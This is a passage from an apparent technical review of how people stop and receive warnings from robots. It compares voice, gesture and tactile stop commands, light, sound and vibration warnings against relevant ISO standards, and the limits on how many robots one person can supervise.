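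Sangchai, Boonpun and colleagues (2025), in *Architecting Large Action Models for Human-in-the-Loop Intelligent Robots*, tested a voice stop on a Universal Robots arm. Three people each said "stop" once, and the software recognised it every time. By the same calculation, the true miss rate could still be as high as 63%. The average stop took 1.41 seconds, nearly seven times as long as in VoiceGuard, probably in part because the system sent the audio to an online transcription service. At 1.5 m/s, a robot would travel 2.1 metres in that time.

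The arm's restart is also a concern because the arm stays stopped only until the user says "okay", whereas ISO 13850 requires a manual reset followed by a separate start command. "Okay" is also a common word. If the software picks it out of a longer sentence, a colleague who asks "Are you okay?" could restart the arm.

### Missed stops and false stops

A recogniser usually gives each possible command a score, and the robot acts on a command if its score is above a threshold. Lowering the threshold makes the robot miss fewer stop commands but also stop more often when nobody has given one.

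*Learning to Assemble the Soma Cube with Legal-Action Masked DQN* (2025) describes a puzzle-solving robot arm that takes spoken commands. The system sends speech to Whisper in one-second pieces and accepts a command only if the confidence is above 0.9 and the text is within two character changes of the expected word. It recognised 94% of commands. The same rule applies to the Korean words for "start", "retry" and "stop", which seems a mistake. A strict threshold makes sense for "start" because a false start can injure someone, but for "stop" the more dangerous error is to reject a real command.

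One way to choose the threshold is to compare how much harm each error does. Stefanakos, Bradley and colleagues (2026) did this in *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* for MammoBot, a two-armed robot that holds patients in position for breast X-rays. They rated an unrecognised stop command as a high hazard, meaning it could credibly lead to patient harm. They rated a false stop, which mainly interrupts the work, as a low hazard.

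False stops can still slow production in a factory. *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (2026) replayed sensor recordings from the assembly of ten motors with workers nearby. A rule that stopped the robot whenever anything came within 20 cm of its table increased production time by 23%. This rule used distance, not voice, but a false voice stop would interrupt work in the same way. If the forklift made 40 false stops per shift and each took two minutes to check and reset, it would lose 80 minutes. Its operators might soon turn the microphones off, and the forklift would then miss every spoken stop command.

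Changing the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. Reducing both requires a cleaner signal or a better detector. The forklift's speech detector, for example, cut false alarms by a factor of almost 40 without missing any more commands. Instructing a language model is a less promising solution. In *Semantic Denial of Service in LLM-Controlled Robots*, Steinberg and Gal (2026) found that telling robots run by such models to ignore false stop cries also made them ignore real warnings.

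### Gestures

Acoustic noise doesn't affect a camera, so gestures are an obvious alternative to voice commands in a loud place. But the camera needs a clear view and enough light, and the person needs a free hand.

The review *Visual Hand Gesture Recognition with Deep Learning* (2025) reports that software recognises still poses reliably, while moving gestures can express more but take longer and are harder to recognise. It also cites findings that robots in public places should use gestures with an established meaning, because these are easier to learn and bystanders can understand them. *FR-GESTURE* (2026), a set of 3,312 images for training rescue robots, is partly consistent with both findings. Its "freeze" command is a fist held at head level with either hand, and some of its signals are ones that firefighters already use. The images show seven people at distances of 1 to 7 metres, which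 includes the range at which a shout starts to fail.

*Hand Gesture Recognition for Collaborative Robots Using Lightweight Deep Learning* (2025) reports 93.5% accuracy for hand gestures that control a robot arm through a webcam, based on 50 test images per gesture. This figure is an average over several gestures, so it doesn't give the rate of missed stop commands. The camera also had a good view of the hand, whereas a worker who is falling or has a sleeve caught in a machine may not be able to make a clear fist in front of a camera.

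A worn sensor can detect a gesture without a view of the hand. The OpenZilo ring contains a motion sensor and a microphone, and a brief upward movement of the hand means "stop". Ten laboratory members used both speech and gestures, first for single commands and then while steering a robot through a task.

| | Speech | Gesture |
|---|---|---|
| Single command: software recognised "stop" | 49 of 50 | 47 of 50 |
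| Single command: robot stopped | 48 of 50 | 46 of 50 |
| Median time from end of command to standstill | 1.32 s | 0.49 s |
| During a task: robot stopped | 47 of 50 | 48 of 50 |
| Median time from cue to standstill | 2.18 s | 1.24 s |

The success rates are too close to show which method is more reliable, and some of the same stops count towards both parts of the study. The difference in speed is much clearer. During a task, the gesture was 0.94 seconds faster than the spoken command, which equals 1.4 metres of travel at 1.5 m/s. The measured times include the person's reaction, but participants were waiting for a cue, so someone taken by surprise would probably need longer.

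The team didn't measure false stops while people went about other activities. This gap is important because workers often raise their hands for other reasons, such as to lift a box or scratch their head. In a separate test on recorded movements, accuracy fell from 95.0% with four gestures to 88.2% with twelve, so a ring meant mainly for stopping a robot should recognise as few other gestures as possible.

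Detecting the gesture also uses less power than detecting speech. From the current each mode draws, the team estimates that the ring would last about 17 hours with only the motion sensor on, but about 5 hours while recording sound continuously, which is too short for an eight-hour shift.

In *Robot Tactile Gesture Recognition Based on Full-body Modular E-skin* (2025), a worker pauses a robot arm by poking its pressure-sensitive skin. The worker has to be within reach of the arm, but that is often when they most need to stop it. A second poke makes the arm resume, which is a serious flaw in a safety control because someone in trouble is likely to poke it more than once.

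### Voice and gesture together

A robot can combine two kinds of command in different ways, and the choice has a large effect on missed stops. In the task part of the OpenZilo study, speech failed in 6% of attempts and gesture in 4%. If a person used both and either one could stop the robot, both would have to fail for it to keep moving. If the failures were independent, this would happen in

$$0.06 \times 0.04 = 0.0024$$

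or about one attempt in 400. If the robot required both commands before it stopped, it would instead miss

$$1 - 0.94 \times 0.96 \approx 0.098$$

or about one in ten. Requiring both would greatly reduce false stops, but for an emergency that is the wrong way round. With either command enough, the false stops from the two methods roughly add up.

The estimate of one in 400 is optimistic because the failures are not fully independent. Both commands come from the same ring, so a flat battery or a lost radio link disables both. A robot that fails to act on a recognised word may also fail to act on a recognised gesture. Using a microphone on the robot for voice and a worn sensor for gestures would mean fewer shared parts.

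Some systems combine speech and gestures to understand requests better, but the delay this adds can make them unsuitable for stopping a robot. In *Safe Multimodal Communication in Human-Robot Collaboration* (Ferrari, Pupa and colleagues, 2023), a person could ask a robot arm for the pasta while pointing to where it was. The software collected speech and gestures for two seconds before merging them into one command. That delay is acceptable for fetching pasta, but a mobile robot moving at 1.5 m/s would travel 3 metres before the software issued a stop command.

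For safety, Ferrari and colleagues relied on a separate system rather than on these commands. It tracked the person with cameras and slowed the robot arm as the arm approached them. When the team switched this system off, the person had to pull their own arm back to avoid being hit. A stop command should also have its own path to the controller, as it does in VoiceGuard, so that the software that interprets other requests can't delay it.

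### When a person cannot reach a button

A voice stop is most useful to a person who has no other way to stop the robot. Someone with little arm strength may need a wheelchair-mounted arm because they cannot reach for things, including a stop button. For this person, even a voice stop that fails one time in seven is much better than none. Homes and clinics are also usually quieter than workshops, and the microphone can be close to the user's mouth.

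MammoBot supports patients with reduced upper-body strength during X-rays, when radiation prevents the radiographer from standing beside them and holding them. Either the patient or the radiographer can halt the arms by saying "stop", and the system continues to monitor the patient. Independent hardware emergency stops remain available. Stefanakos and colleagues call for more than one way to stop the robot, at least one of them safety-rated, and require the robot to respond to the radiographer's manual or spoken commands in under one second. VoiceGuard's stop would meet that limit, but the 1.41-second stop on the Universal Robots arm would be too slow.

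Another solution is to give the stop button to somebody else. *Somatic Safety* (2025) describes a workshop in which a dancer with their prostheses removed leaned back on cushions near a moving robot arm, while a second person watched with a hand over the button. The arm suddenly moved towards the dancer's legs, and the second person pressed the button about two seconds later, when the arm was already close to the dancer's thigh. This can work for a short session, but a person who uses a robot at home every day would need someone with them constantly, which defeats much of the purpose of having the robot.

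A voice stop may also work less well for some of the people who need it most, because a condition that limits arm movement can also affect speech. *Talking to Robots* (Pekarek Rosin, Gachot and colleagues, 2025) compared four leading speech recognisers on eight sets of recordings, including noisy, accented and impaired speech. Their performance varied considerably despite similar scores on standard tests, and some produced words that nobody had said. A manufacturer therefore can't rely on standard test scores and should test the stop with the intended users, including when they are tired or in pain. VoiceGuard has been tested only with laboratory members, and a study with wheelchair users is awaiting ethical approval.

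## Experiments comparing visual, auditory and haptic warnings

In the workshop example, a robot's horn gave a worker in earmuffs only 1.3 to 2.4 seconds' warning. Noise doesn't mask a flashing light or a vibrating wristband, but the worker still has to notice the signal while doing something else. Experiments that compare visual, auditory and haptic warnings usually give people a demanding task and measure how quickly they respond to signals and how many they miss. Much of this research concerns pilots, drivers and soldiers, so its results apply to factory workers only indirectly.

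### Why a busy sense misses signals

Most people can drive and listen to the radio, but nobody can safely drive and read a newspaper. Older theories treated attention as a single pool of mental effort, which doesn't explain why some pairs of tasks interfere so much more than others. The psychologist Christopher Wickens compared more than 50 studies of people doing two tasks at once and concluded that there are several pools. This is *multiple resource theory*. According to Wickens, in *Multiple Resources and Mental Workload* (2008), two tasks interfere more if they overlap in any of these respects:

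- the stage of processing (perceiving and thinking, or choosing and carrying out an action)
- the type of information (spatial or verbal)
- the sense (sight or hearing)
- the kind of vision (focal vision, which people use to read and recognise things, or ambient vision, which covers the whole visual field and picks up movement)

A simple version of the theory turns this into a score. Each task gets 0 points if it is automatic, 1 if it is easy and 2 if it is difficult. The pair then gets another point for each respect in which the tasks overlap, so

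$$\text{interference} = D_1 + D_2 + C,$$

where $D_1$ and $D_2$ are the demands of the two tasks and $C$ is the overlap. The maximum is 8.

Suppose a worker has a difficult task, inspecting small parts (2 points), and an easy one, responding to warnings from a robot (1 point). A warning symbol on a screen overlaps with the inspection in all four respects, for a score of 2 + 1 + 4 = 7. A light flashing at the edge of the worker's view relies on ambient vision, so it scores 6. A beep scores 5 if the worker has to work out where it came from and 4 otherwise.

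Wickens reports a driving-simulator test of a slightly modified version of the model, with three levels of road difficulty and three ways of presenting a second task. The model accounted for 98% of the variation in how drivers responded to unexpected hazards and 92% of the variation in the second task. It predicted lane-keeping poorly, partly because drivers protected that task at the expense of the others. The test had only nine conditions, which makes the 98% less impressive. Wickens notes that such scores can rank designs but can't show whether any is good enough.

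*Effect of task interruption on the situation awareness of air traffic controllers* provides some further support. Average situation awareness scores were lowest, at about 50, when a visual task interrupted another visual task, and highest, at 74.5, when a visual task interrupted an auditory one.

The theory applies mainly to overloaded people. Someone with attention to spare can notice a light, a beep or a vibration about equally well, so a test on volunteers with nothing else to do may miss differences that matter on a factory floor.

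Wickens's 2008 model also left out touch. *Multi-modal Interruptions on Primary Task* describes a later experiment in which Scerra and Brill gave people a touch-based counting task and a second task that used sight, hearing or touch. Their results supported adding touch to the model, though researchers have studied touch much less than sight and hearing.

### How far the senses share attention

Several experiments show that the senses share some mental resources, so a worker absorbed in looking at something hears and feels warnings less well than usual.

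Raveh and Lavie (2014), in *Load-induced inattentional deafness*, asked people to listen for a tone while they searched for something on a screen. In four experiments, people were worse at detecting the tone when the search was harder, even when the tone sounded on half of the trials and so they fully expected it.

People can miss touch signals too. Murphy and Dalton (2016), in *Out of Touch?*, had 16 people look for an X or an N in a ring of six letters that appeared for a tenth of a second. On half the trials, a device taped to one palm also vibrated for 20 milliseconds, and people then reported whether they had felt it.

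| | Easy search | Hard search |
|---|---|---|
| Vibrations that people noticed | 91% | 88% |
| Trials without a vibration on which people reported one | 14% | 31% |
| Correct answers overall | 89% | 79% |

When people ignored the letters, they were right 97 to 98% of the time, so the vibration was easy enough to feel. The harder search mostly made people report vibrations that had not happened, and they missed only slightly more real ones. Workers who made this kind of error with a wristband might look up for no reason and gradually lose trust in the device. But people in the experiment were asked about a vibration on every trial, which probably encouraged guessing. A real warning would be much rarer and could last much longer than 20 milliseconds.

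A longer signal does not guarantee that people will notice it. *Losing Your Touch?* (Murphy and Dalton, 2023) reports that some people whose attention was elsewhere missed a vibration that lasted 3.5 seconds and moved across six places on their skin. A robot moving at 1.5 m/s travels more than 5 metres in that time.

The highest miss rates come from *The Role of Cognitive and Perceptual Loads in Inattentional Deafness*, in which 20 people guided simulated aircraft while listening for alarms, with no machine noise to mask them. They missed 29% of the alarms when they had few aircraft to guide and 46% when they had more. With no other task, they missed only 2%, so the alarms were clearly audible. People busy with a demanding task could also miss a horn that meets every acoustic requirement.

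Repeating an alarm should help. If each alarm had an independent 46% chance of going unnoticed, people would miss three in a row about 10% of the time. The real figure is probably higher, because a person too busy to notice the first alarm is likely to be just as busy a second later.

The experiments gave conflicting results about what kind of work makes people miss warnings. Raveh and Lavie found that a harder visual search was enough to cause misses. In the aircraft test, having more aircraft to watch made no significant difference, but having more to guide did. Watching extra aircraft may not have been demanding enough to use up people's visual attention. In a workplace, it is safest to assume that both close visual work and hard thinking make warnings easier to miss.

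*Can Limitations of Visuospatial Attention Be Circumvented?* (Wahn and König, 2017) partly explains when the senses compete. It distinguishes spatial attention, which people use to follow where something is, from object-based attention, which they use to judge what it is. In the experiments it reviews, people tracked several moving dots on a screen. Judging the pitch of a sound at the same time drew on separate attentional resources, but locating a sound or vibration interfered with the tracking as much as a second visual task did.

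A worker tracking several moving vehicles is already using spatial attention, so a wristband or belt that vibrates on the left or right to show where a robot is might compete with that task. A vibration that only means "stop" should compete less. The direction cue may work better for someone inspecting parts, since Wahn and König describe people who searched a screen faster when a second, location-based task used touch instead of sight.

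### What the combined studies found

*A Meta-Analysis of Vibrotactile and Visual Information Displays for Improving Task Performance* (Prewett, Elliott and colleagues, 2012) combined the results of 45 studies of vibration, which reduces the influence of any one small or unusual study. Adding vibration to a task or to existing visual signals improved performance. Vibration was also an effective substitute for a visual alert, but not for a visual direction cue.

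*Tactile Displays for Soldier Systems* (Elliott, Mortimer and Skinner, 2019) describes an earlier review of 64 studies of touch, sight or both. That review found that vibration was particularly helpful when added to an existing system, including for directions. The two reviews are compatible, because a direction cue can be useful as an extra without being enough by itself. A robot builder could therefore use a vibrating belt to make a worker look up, and a light on the robot to show where it is.

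In a third meta-analysis, Lu and colleagues (2013) looked at people who had to interrupt a visual task. They found that people performed better when the interrupting task used touch than when it was also visual, according to Moon, Baek and Seo (2016) in *Effect of Redundant Haptic Information on Task Performance during Visuo-Tactile Task Interruption*.

These reviews are good evidence that people benefit from signals to a less busy sense, but weaker evidence about warnings for people near robots, because they combine very different tasks and many of the signals were not warnings of danger. An average across such studies can't predict how many workers would miss a warning from a particular wristband.

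### Vibration signals for people on the move

People can feel a faint vibration more easily at a desk than while climbing or carrying something. Elliott and colleagues describe a test with 31 soldiers who walked, climbed and crawled around an obstacle course. Another soldier followed them and gave four commands, using either ordinary hand signals or a sensor glove. The glove recognised each gesture and sent the command to a vest with 20 vibrating devices, which produced a different pattern for each command.

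The soldiers detected every vibration signal, including those that arrived during strenuous movement. They detected significantly fewer hand signals and took longer to notice them. The same was true when they walked through woodland looking for small orange flags. They found slightly more flags with the vest, 10.6 on average compared with 9.7, but this difference could be due to chance.

The test gave vibration an advantage because the person making the hand signals was behind the soldier, who had to turn round to see them. The comparison is realistic for a robot that approaches a worker from behind, but less relevant to a light in full view. The soldiers also knew that signals were coming and wore a vest that covered much of the torso. A single small motor on the wrist could be much easier to miss.

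Soldiers identified hand signals and vibrations about equally well when they detected them. After training, they could remember four patterns. An untrained visitor to a factory would probably understand only that something had happened.

### Warning lights on a meat-cutting robot

In *Safe and Transparent Robots for Human-in-the-Loop Meat Processing* (2025), Parekh, Grothoff and colleagues fitted a Universal Robots arm with an electric carving knife and LED lights. The lights are green during normal operation, yellow when an overhead camera detects a hand near the robot's working area, and red when the hand enters it, at which point the robot stops. They chose lights partly because sound may be impractical in a noisy factory.

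Ten meat-processing experts and ten robotics experts watched the robot cut pork. They rated a version with automatic stops and lights as safer than one with only a manual emergency stop, and 17 of the 20 preferred the automatic stop. The experts liked the system as a whole, but the researchers didn't measure how quickly anyone noticed the lights or compare them with a sound or a vibration. It is reasonable to assume that lights have an advantage in noise, but this study didn't test that.

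The design also shows how a warning light can mislead. In a separate test without the knife, five people reached into the robot's area 50 times, and the camera detected the hand 47 times. The paper calls this 96%, but it is 94%. The same camera controls both the stop and the lights, so when it misses a hand, the robot keeps moving and the light stays green, which falsely reassures the worker while their hand is in the robot's area. A light driven by the robot's movement would avoid this, because it could show that the arm was moving whether or not the camera had detected anyone.

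Red also has several meanings on this robot. It can mean that a hand is too close, that the knife has hit something hard, or that a cut may be poor. A worker who has often seen red for poor cuts may be slow to pull a hand away. Separate lights for danger and cut quality would remove the ambiguity.

### What ISO 11428 and ISO 11429 require

ISO 11428 (1996) covers visual danger signals. People must be able to see the signal clearly in any lighting that may occur and distinguish it from other lights. The signal must also have only one meaning in the area. Warnings are yellow or orange-yellow, and emergency signals are red. A luminous surface must be at least five times as bright as its background for a warning and at least ten times as bright for an emergency. A flashing emergency signal should flash two or three times per second.

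The brightness rule is easy to meet indoors and hard to meet in sunlight. The luminance of a matt surface, in candelas per square metre, is

$$L = \frac{\rho E}{\pi},$$

where $E$ is the light falling on it in lux and $\rho$ is the share it reflects. A wall that reflects half of the light in a 500-lux workshop has a luminance of about 80 cd/m². A warning light in front of it needs 400 cd/m² and an emergency light 800. Beside an open loading door, where the sun might provide 50,000 lux, the same wall reaches about 8,000 cd/m². The warning light then needs 40,000 cd/m² and the emergency light 80,000.

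Some vehicles and robots project a coloured spot or line onto the floor to show where they are going. This can warn a person before the machine comes round a corner, but the projection is hard to see on a brightly lit floor. To make a spot five times as bright as the floor around it, the projector must add four times as much light as is already there. In a workshop lit to 500 lux, that is 2,000 lux. Beside a sunny door, where the floor receives 50,000 lux, it is 200,000 lux, roughly twice as much as direct midday sun. Floor projections are therefore a poor choice for robots that drive in and out of buildings.

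ISO 11429, also from 1996, coordinates lights and sounds so that they give the same message. Red lights and urgent, changing sounds mean danger, yellow means caution, blue means that action is required, and green means that conditions are normal or a danger has passed. The colours on the meat-cutting robot broadly follow this system, except that they signal danger for an uncertain cut, which is hardly dangerous. The standard doesn't cover vibration, so it gives wristband makers no common pattern for "danger". A worker who moves between two factories might have to relearn the patterns or might confuse them.

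### When each kind of signal fails

People miss a warning light when they are not looking at it or when something blocks their view. Mounting lights on all sides of a robot partly solves this, but does not help a worker bent over a bench. Welding masks and dirty safety glasses can also hide a light, and glare can wash it out. Colour is unreliable by itself because about one man in 12 has some difficulty telling colours apart, most often red and green. A light that changes from steady green to flashing red is therefore safer than one that changes only its colour.

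Sound reaches people who are facing the wrong way, but noise can mask it and hearing protectors can delay a reaction to it. Another drawback, in Wickens's account, is *auditory pre-emption*, in which a sound can pull attention away from a more important task. This is useful when a robot is about to hit someone, but dangerous when the robot is only passing a person who is guiding a saw.

Vibration warnings work in the dark and in noise, but other movement on the skin can interfere with them. According to Elliott and colleagues, people are most sensitive to vibration at about 250 Hz. A grinder or impact wrench that shakes the hand at similar frequencies could mask a signal on the wrist, and thick gloves or sleeves could keep the device from pressing firmly against the skin. A belt moves the signal away from the tool, though heavy clothing under it may weaken the vibration.

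The more basic problem is that a worn device only warns the people who wear it. Suppose workers have a charged wristband on for 90% of the time they spend near robots and notice 95% of its signals. The share of warnings that reach them is

$$0.90 \times 0.95 = 0.855,$$

so they miss about one warning in seven. A perfect vibration motor would still leave one in ten. In this example, getting people to charge and wear the device would do more for safety than making the signal stronger. The robot could also check for a working band and slow down near anyone without one, but it would then need another way to detect visitors.

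People also differ in which signals they notice. Arroyo and Selker, in *Interruptions*, compared heat, smell, sound, vibration and light as ways to interrupt someone. Differences between people were much more notable than differences between the senses, and depended on what people had been exposed to earlier in life. Employers should therefore test a warning on the people who will rely on it. They could let workers adjust a wristband's signal, but only within limits that keep it noticeable.

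### Whether two signals are better than one

Giving the same warning in two ways, called *redundancy*, is an obvious remedy for all these failures. The meta-analyses generally favour it, but it does not always make people respond faster.

In *Auditory–tactile presentation accelerates target detection in a multitasking situation*, Gaillet, Suied and colleagues (2025) tested sound and vibration in a soundproof booth. Their 21 participants pressed a trigger when they heard a burst of noise at 64 dB(A), felt a vibration from a belt, or received both at once. This was their only task in one session, but in the other they also did four simulated piloting tasks, including following radio instructions.

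| Signal | Average response, no other task | Average response, with piloting tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | 260 ms | 599 ms |
| Vibration | 323 ms | 626 ms |
| Both, on the same side | 256 ms | 548 ms |
| Both, on opposite sides | 256 ms | 550 ms |

When people had nothing else to do, they responded no faster to sound and vibration together than to sound alone. When they were busy, they responded to the combination 51 ms faster than to sound alone and 78 ms faster than to vibration alone. These differences were 0.62 and 0.89 standard deviations (Cohen's *d*), which psychologists usually class as medium and large.

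A robot moving at 1.5 m/s travels only about 8 cm in the 51 ms gained. Across all the signals, the piloting tasks slowed people by an average of 307 ms, in which the same robot travels 46 cm. A second signal therefore makes up for only a small part of the time a busy worker loses to the task.

The results fit a simple explanation called the *race model*, in which people respond to whichever signal they detect first. Suppose a person takes either 500 or 700 ms to respond to a sound, with equal probability, and the same is true of a vibration. Each signal alone gives an average of 600 ms. With both, the response is slow only if both signals are slow, which happens a quarter of the time, so the average is

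$$0.75 \times 500 + 0.25 \times 700 = 550 \text{ ms}.$$

This can happen without the brain combining the two signals. The model also explains why redundancy didn't help people with no other task. They detected the sound quickly and consistently, so they seldom detected the vibration first. In a loud workshop, where people might detect the sound after the vibration or not at all, adding vibration could help much more than it did in the booth.

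Combining sound and vibration helped less with missed signals, which were not significantly rarer than with sound alone. People missed vibration alone most often, perhaps because the team had kept it weak enough to be inaudible. Counting any response after 2 seconds as a miss, people missed 0.1% of signals when they had no other task and 11% when they were busy. For a worker near a robot, missing a warning is much worse than responding to it 51 ms later.

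In a larger experiment, *Improving target detection in visual search through the augmenting multi sensory cues* (2013) tested 60 people who searched for targets across several screens. They did significantly better with sound and vibration together than with no cue. This result shows that the combined cues helped, but not that they worked better than either cue alone.

Adding a third signal to a warning may not help. *Influence of Multi-Modal Warning Interface on Takeover Efficiency of Autonomous High-Speed Train* measured how long people took to take control of an automated train after a warning. They were significantly faster with light and sound than with light alone. With vibration added, the improvement over light alone was no longer significant. The test may have been too small to detect a difference, so this doesn't prove that vibration slowed people down. But people moved their eyes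 more often when a warning included vibration, so they may have been looking around for its cause.

Redundancy can also trade speed for accuracy. Moon and colleagues write that, in the meta-analysis by Lu and colleagues, redundant sound made responses more accurate but slower. That is acceptable for a message such as "collect the finished parts", but less suitable when a robot is a metre away and the person needs only to step back.

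Adding signals can also disturb workers more. A horn may be dangerous if it startles someone beside a blade, though the same reaction may be harmless in an open aisle. Adding a flash and a vibration to every minor message would annoy workers further. A sensible compromise is to use a steady light for routine movement and add sound and vibration only when the robot is on course to hit someone. This also keeps the strongest signals rare, which matters more when several robots can send alerts at once.

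The best argument for using two kinds of warning is that they can fail under different conditions. If workers miss 14.5% of vibration warnings, as in the wristband example, and 30% of warning lights, they would miss both only about 4% of the time if the failures were independent. But the failures can share a cause, as they can with combined voice and gesture commands. For example, someone bent over a grinder has a blocked view, a shaking hand and noise in both ears. Designers should therefore choose a second signal that works where the first is most likely to fail.

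The table below applies this to common conditions. The entries for sunlight, gloves and tools are based on the reasoning above, not on trials with robots.

| Condition | Light | Sound | Vibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very loud workplace, or hearing protectors | Good if in view | Poor | Good |
| Worker facing away, or view blocked | Poor | Good unless masked | Good |
| Bright sunlight | Poor, especially floor projections | Unaffected | Unaffected |
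| Close visual work | Easy to miss | Better, but people still miss it | Better, but people still miss it |
| Vibrating tool or thick gloves | Good if in view | Often masked by the tool | Poor at the wrist, probably better at the waist |
| Visitor with no worn device | Usable | Usable | None |
| Worker needs to know where the robot is | Good if in view | Fair with a broadband alarm, poor with hearing protectors | Useful as an addition to a light |

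## Several robots in one space: divided attention and the reach of a stop

On a floor with several robots, warnings may come from two directions at once, and a stop command may halt the wrong machine. For more than twenty years, researchers have studied how people divide their attention among robots, mostly to find out how many robots one person can run. They have done much less work on which robots a stop should reach.

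### How many robots one person can supervise

*Neglect time* is how long a person can expect to ignore a robot before its performance falls below an acceptable level. *Interaction time* is how long the person then needs to get it working well again. Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005), in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, calculate fan-out from these two times:

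$$\text{fan-out} = \frac{\text{neglect time}}{\text{interaction time}} + 1$$

While one robot runs unattended, the person can help as many others as its neglect time allows. The "plus one" is the unattended robot. If each robot can run for 60 seconds and then needs 15 seconds of help, the fan-out is 60/15 + 1 = 5.

This assumes that no robot ever has to wait. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, add the waiting time to the interaction time. If each robot waits 15 seconds before the person gets to it, the fan-out falls to

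$$\frac{60}{15 + 15} + 1 = 3$$

Five robots would also keep the person busy without a break, because five 15-second interactions fill the whole 75-second cycle. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which people performed much worse once they were busy more than 70% of the time. In this example, 70% is 52.5 seconds per cycle, which is enough for three robots.

The formula also assumes that all the robots are alike. For a mixed team, Crandall and colleagues check whether each robot's neglect time is long enough for the person to help all the others. Suppose one of the five robots carries glass and can run unattended for only 30 seconds. Helping the other four takes 60 seconds, so the glass carrier would be 30 seconds overdue on every round. The person could supervise it with only two of the others, which reduces the team from five robots to three.

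A worker with another job can supervise even fewer robots. *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* (Olsen and Goodrich, 2003) defines a robot's *attention demand* as the share of a person's time it takes up. In the example this is 15/75, or 20%. Someone whose own work takes 80% of their attention could supervise one such robot, and only if they could interrupt that work at any moment.

### The experiments behind the models

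In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood (2004) gave people more simulated robots than they could use and measured how many were active on average. Groups of eight competed for cash prizes to find ten targets in a maze, with 18 robots each. The robots differed in how they dealt with obstacles.

| Robot | Fan-out, 35% obstacles | Fan-out, 22% obstacles | Fan-out, 35% obstacles and a screen that people had to scroll |
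|---|---|---|---|
| Stops at an obstacle | 1.46 | 1.84 | 1.12 |
| Bounces off and tries again | 2.94 | 3.36 | 2.47 |
| Plans a route around nearby obstacles | 5.11 | 9.09 | 3.97 |

The results range from about one robot to nine for the same kind of task, so a fan-out figure means little without a description of the robot, its surroundings and the controls.

Tripling the speed of the simplest robots also cut fan-out from 2.54 to 0.89, so people could not keep even one robot going all the time. Faster robots ran into obstacles sooner and needed new instructions more often. A lower speed limit could therefore make robots easier to supervise and shorten their stopping distance.

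Olsen and Wood first tried to measure neglect time by leaving a robot alone until it got stuck. The estimates were too high, because people did not trust the robots to solve small problems and stepped in early. In *Fan-Out Revisited*, Perkins, Johnson and colleagues (2025) account for this with a model that separates how long a robot can manage by itself from how long the person thinks it can. In their study, the two most common earlier models both overestimated fan-out. Fan-out falls further below its upper limit as the gap between the person's estimate and the robot's real ability widens.

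Crandall and colleagues tested whether measurements from individual robots could predict a team's performance. After measuring neglect and interaction times in simulation, they asked 24 other people to run three simulated robots at once. The predicted completion times mostly agreed with the measured ones. In the more complex mazes, though, people with the more demanding robots finished sooner than predicted, because they stationed robots in different areas and ignored any that had no target nearby. This strategy is sensible for searching a maze, but on a factory floor an ignored robot could still hit someone.

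The team also had eight people drive a real robot through a condemned building. A control method that had been clearly better in simulation lost some of its advantage, largely because the real robot's estimate of its own position was imprecise. Fan-out figures from simulations may therefore be too high for real robots.

Cummings and Mitchell studied waiting times with 12 people, who each supervised four simulated military drones. Drones waited an average of 35 seconds when queuing behind another drone, but 264 seconds when the operator had not noticed their problem. Unnoticed problems accounted for 63% of all waiting time in the easier missions and 72% in the harder ones. Including waiting time reduced the predicted fan-out by 36% to 67%, depending on how much the software helped.

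The 36% reduction was for the most automated version, in which the drones carried out the main actions unless the operator objected within 30 seconds. Another version highlighted busy periods in advance and suggested schedule changes. In the harder missions, people using it became so absorbed in improving the schedule that they neglected the drones. Only three people tried each version, so the percentages are rough, but the finding is a reason for caution about giving a floor worker a fleet dashboard.

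Commanding robots in groups can raise fan-out. Perkins (2025), in *A Predictive Model for Understanding and Enhancing Scalability of Human-Multi-Agent Teams*, found that large teams need this, but that it makes individual robots harder to observe and direct. This is a serious safety drawback because someone who sees a robot heading for a colleague needs to stop that particular robot.

### Supervisors at screens and workers on the floor

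Olsen and Wood, Crandall and colleagues, and Cummings and Mitchell all studied supervisors at screens. None of the supervisors could be hit by the robots they were running, and none had another job to do on the same floor as the robots. Some of Crandall's participants did sums or played Tetris as a second task, but at the same desk.

Much of the recent work does not test people who share a space with several robots. In *Attune*, Zhou, Hong and Porfirio (2026) recorded where people looked while watching videos of two robots, and found that gaze patterns varied between people. *Better Situational Awareness in AR-HRC* (2026) comes closer to factory conditions because participants walk between stations and solve word puzzles while keeping track of a robot, but it uses only one robot. According to the survey *Networked Humanoid Intelligence* (2026), few studies have looked at social interaction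 with several humanoids at once. It is also unclear what should happen when two robots track the same person and make conflicting predictions about what that person intends to do.

Fan-out also measures productivity rather than danger. A robot can be working at full efficiency while it is on course to hit someone, and its neglect time would not reflect this. Crandall and colleagues suggest designers could instead use the time for which they are 90% confident a robot will not fail. Even that would be far too lax for a safety limit. A robot with a 75-second cycle goes through 48 cycles an hour, so a 10% chance of failure in each would mean about five failures an hour.

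These models still help show why a system should not depend on a person noticing a problem. If full-time supervisors leave drones waiting for minutes before they notice, a worker with another job cannot be the main protection against several moving robots.

### When alerts overlap

Suppose each robot sounds an alert for 15 seconds every ten minutes, at times unrelated to the other robots. Each is then alerting 2.5% of the time. With $n$ robots, the chance that at least one other is already alerting when an alert begins is

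$$1 - (1 - 0.025)^{\,n-1}$$

| Robots | Alerts per hour | Alert begins during another | Alert overlaps with another at some point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 18 | 5% | 10% |
| 6 | 36 | 12% | 23% |
| 12 | 72 | 24% | 43% |

With three robots, one alert starts during another about once an hour. With twelve, this happens about 17 times an hour, so four times as many robots produce roughly 20 times as many overlaps. The actual number may be higher, because a blocked aisle can trigger alerts from several robots at once.

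Overlap is worst for sound. Ten equal horns at the same distance are together 10 dB louder than one, because $10\log_{10}(10) = 10$. But each horn must be heard over the other nine, which are together about 9.5 dB louder than it is. Even one other horn of the same pitch and level leaves an alarm 10 dB short of the octave-band margin in ISO 7731. Turning up all the horns equally does not help, because the differences between them stay the same. The worker hears a louder noise but can't tell how many robots are coming or from where.

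Chemical plants and power stations had this problem long before robot fleets did. In process control, an *alarm flood* is commonly defined as more than ten alarms in ten minutes for one operator. Industry guidance treats about one alarm every ten minutes as acceptable over long periods and about two as the most an operator can manage. The twelve robots in the example would exceed the flood limit, and even three would exceed the long-term limit.

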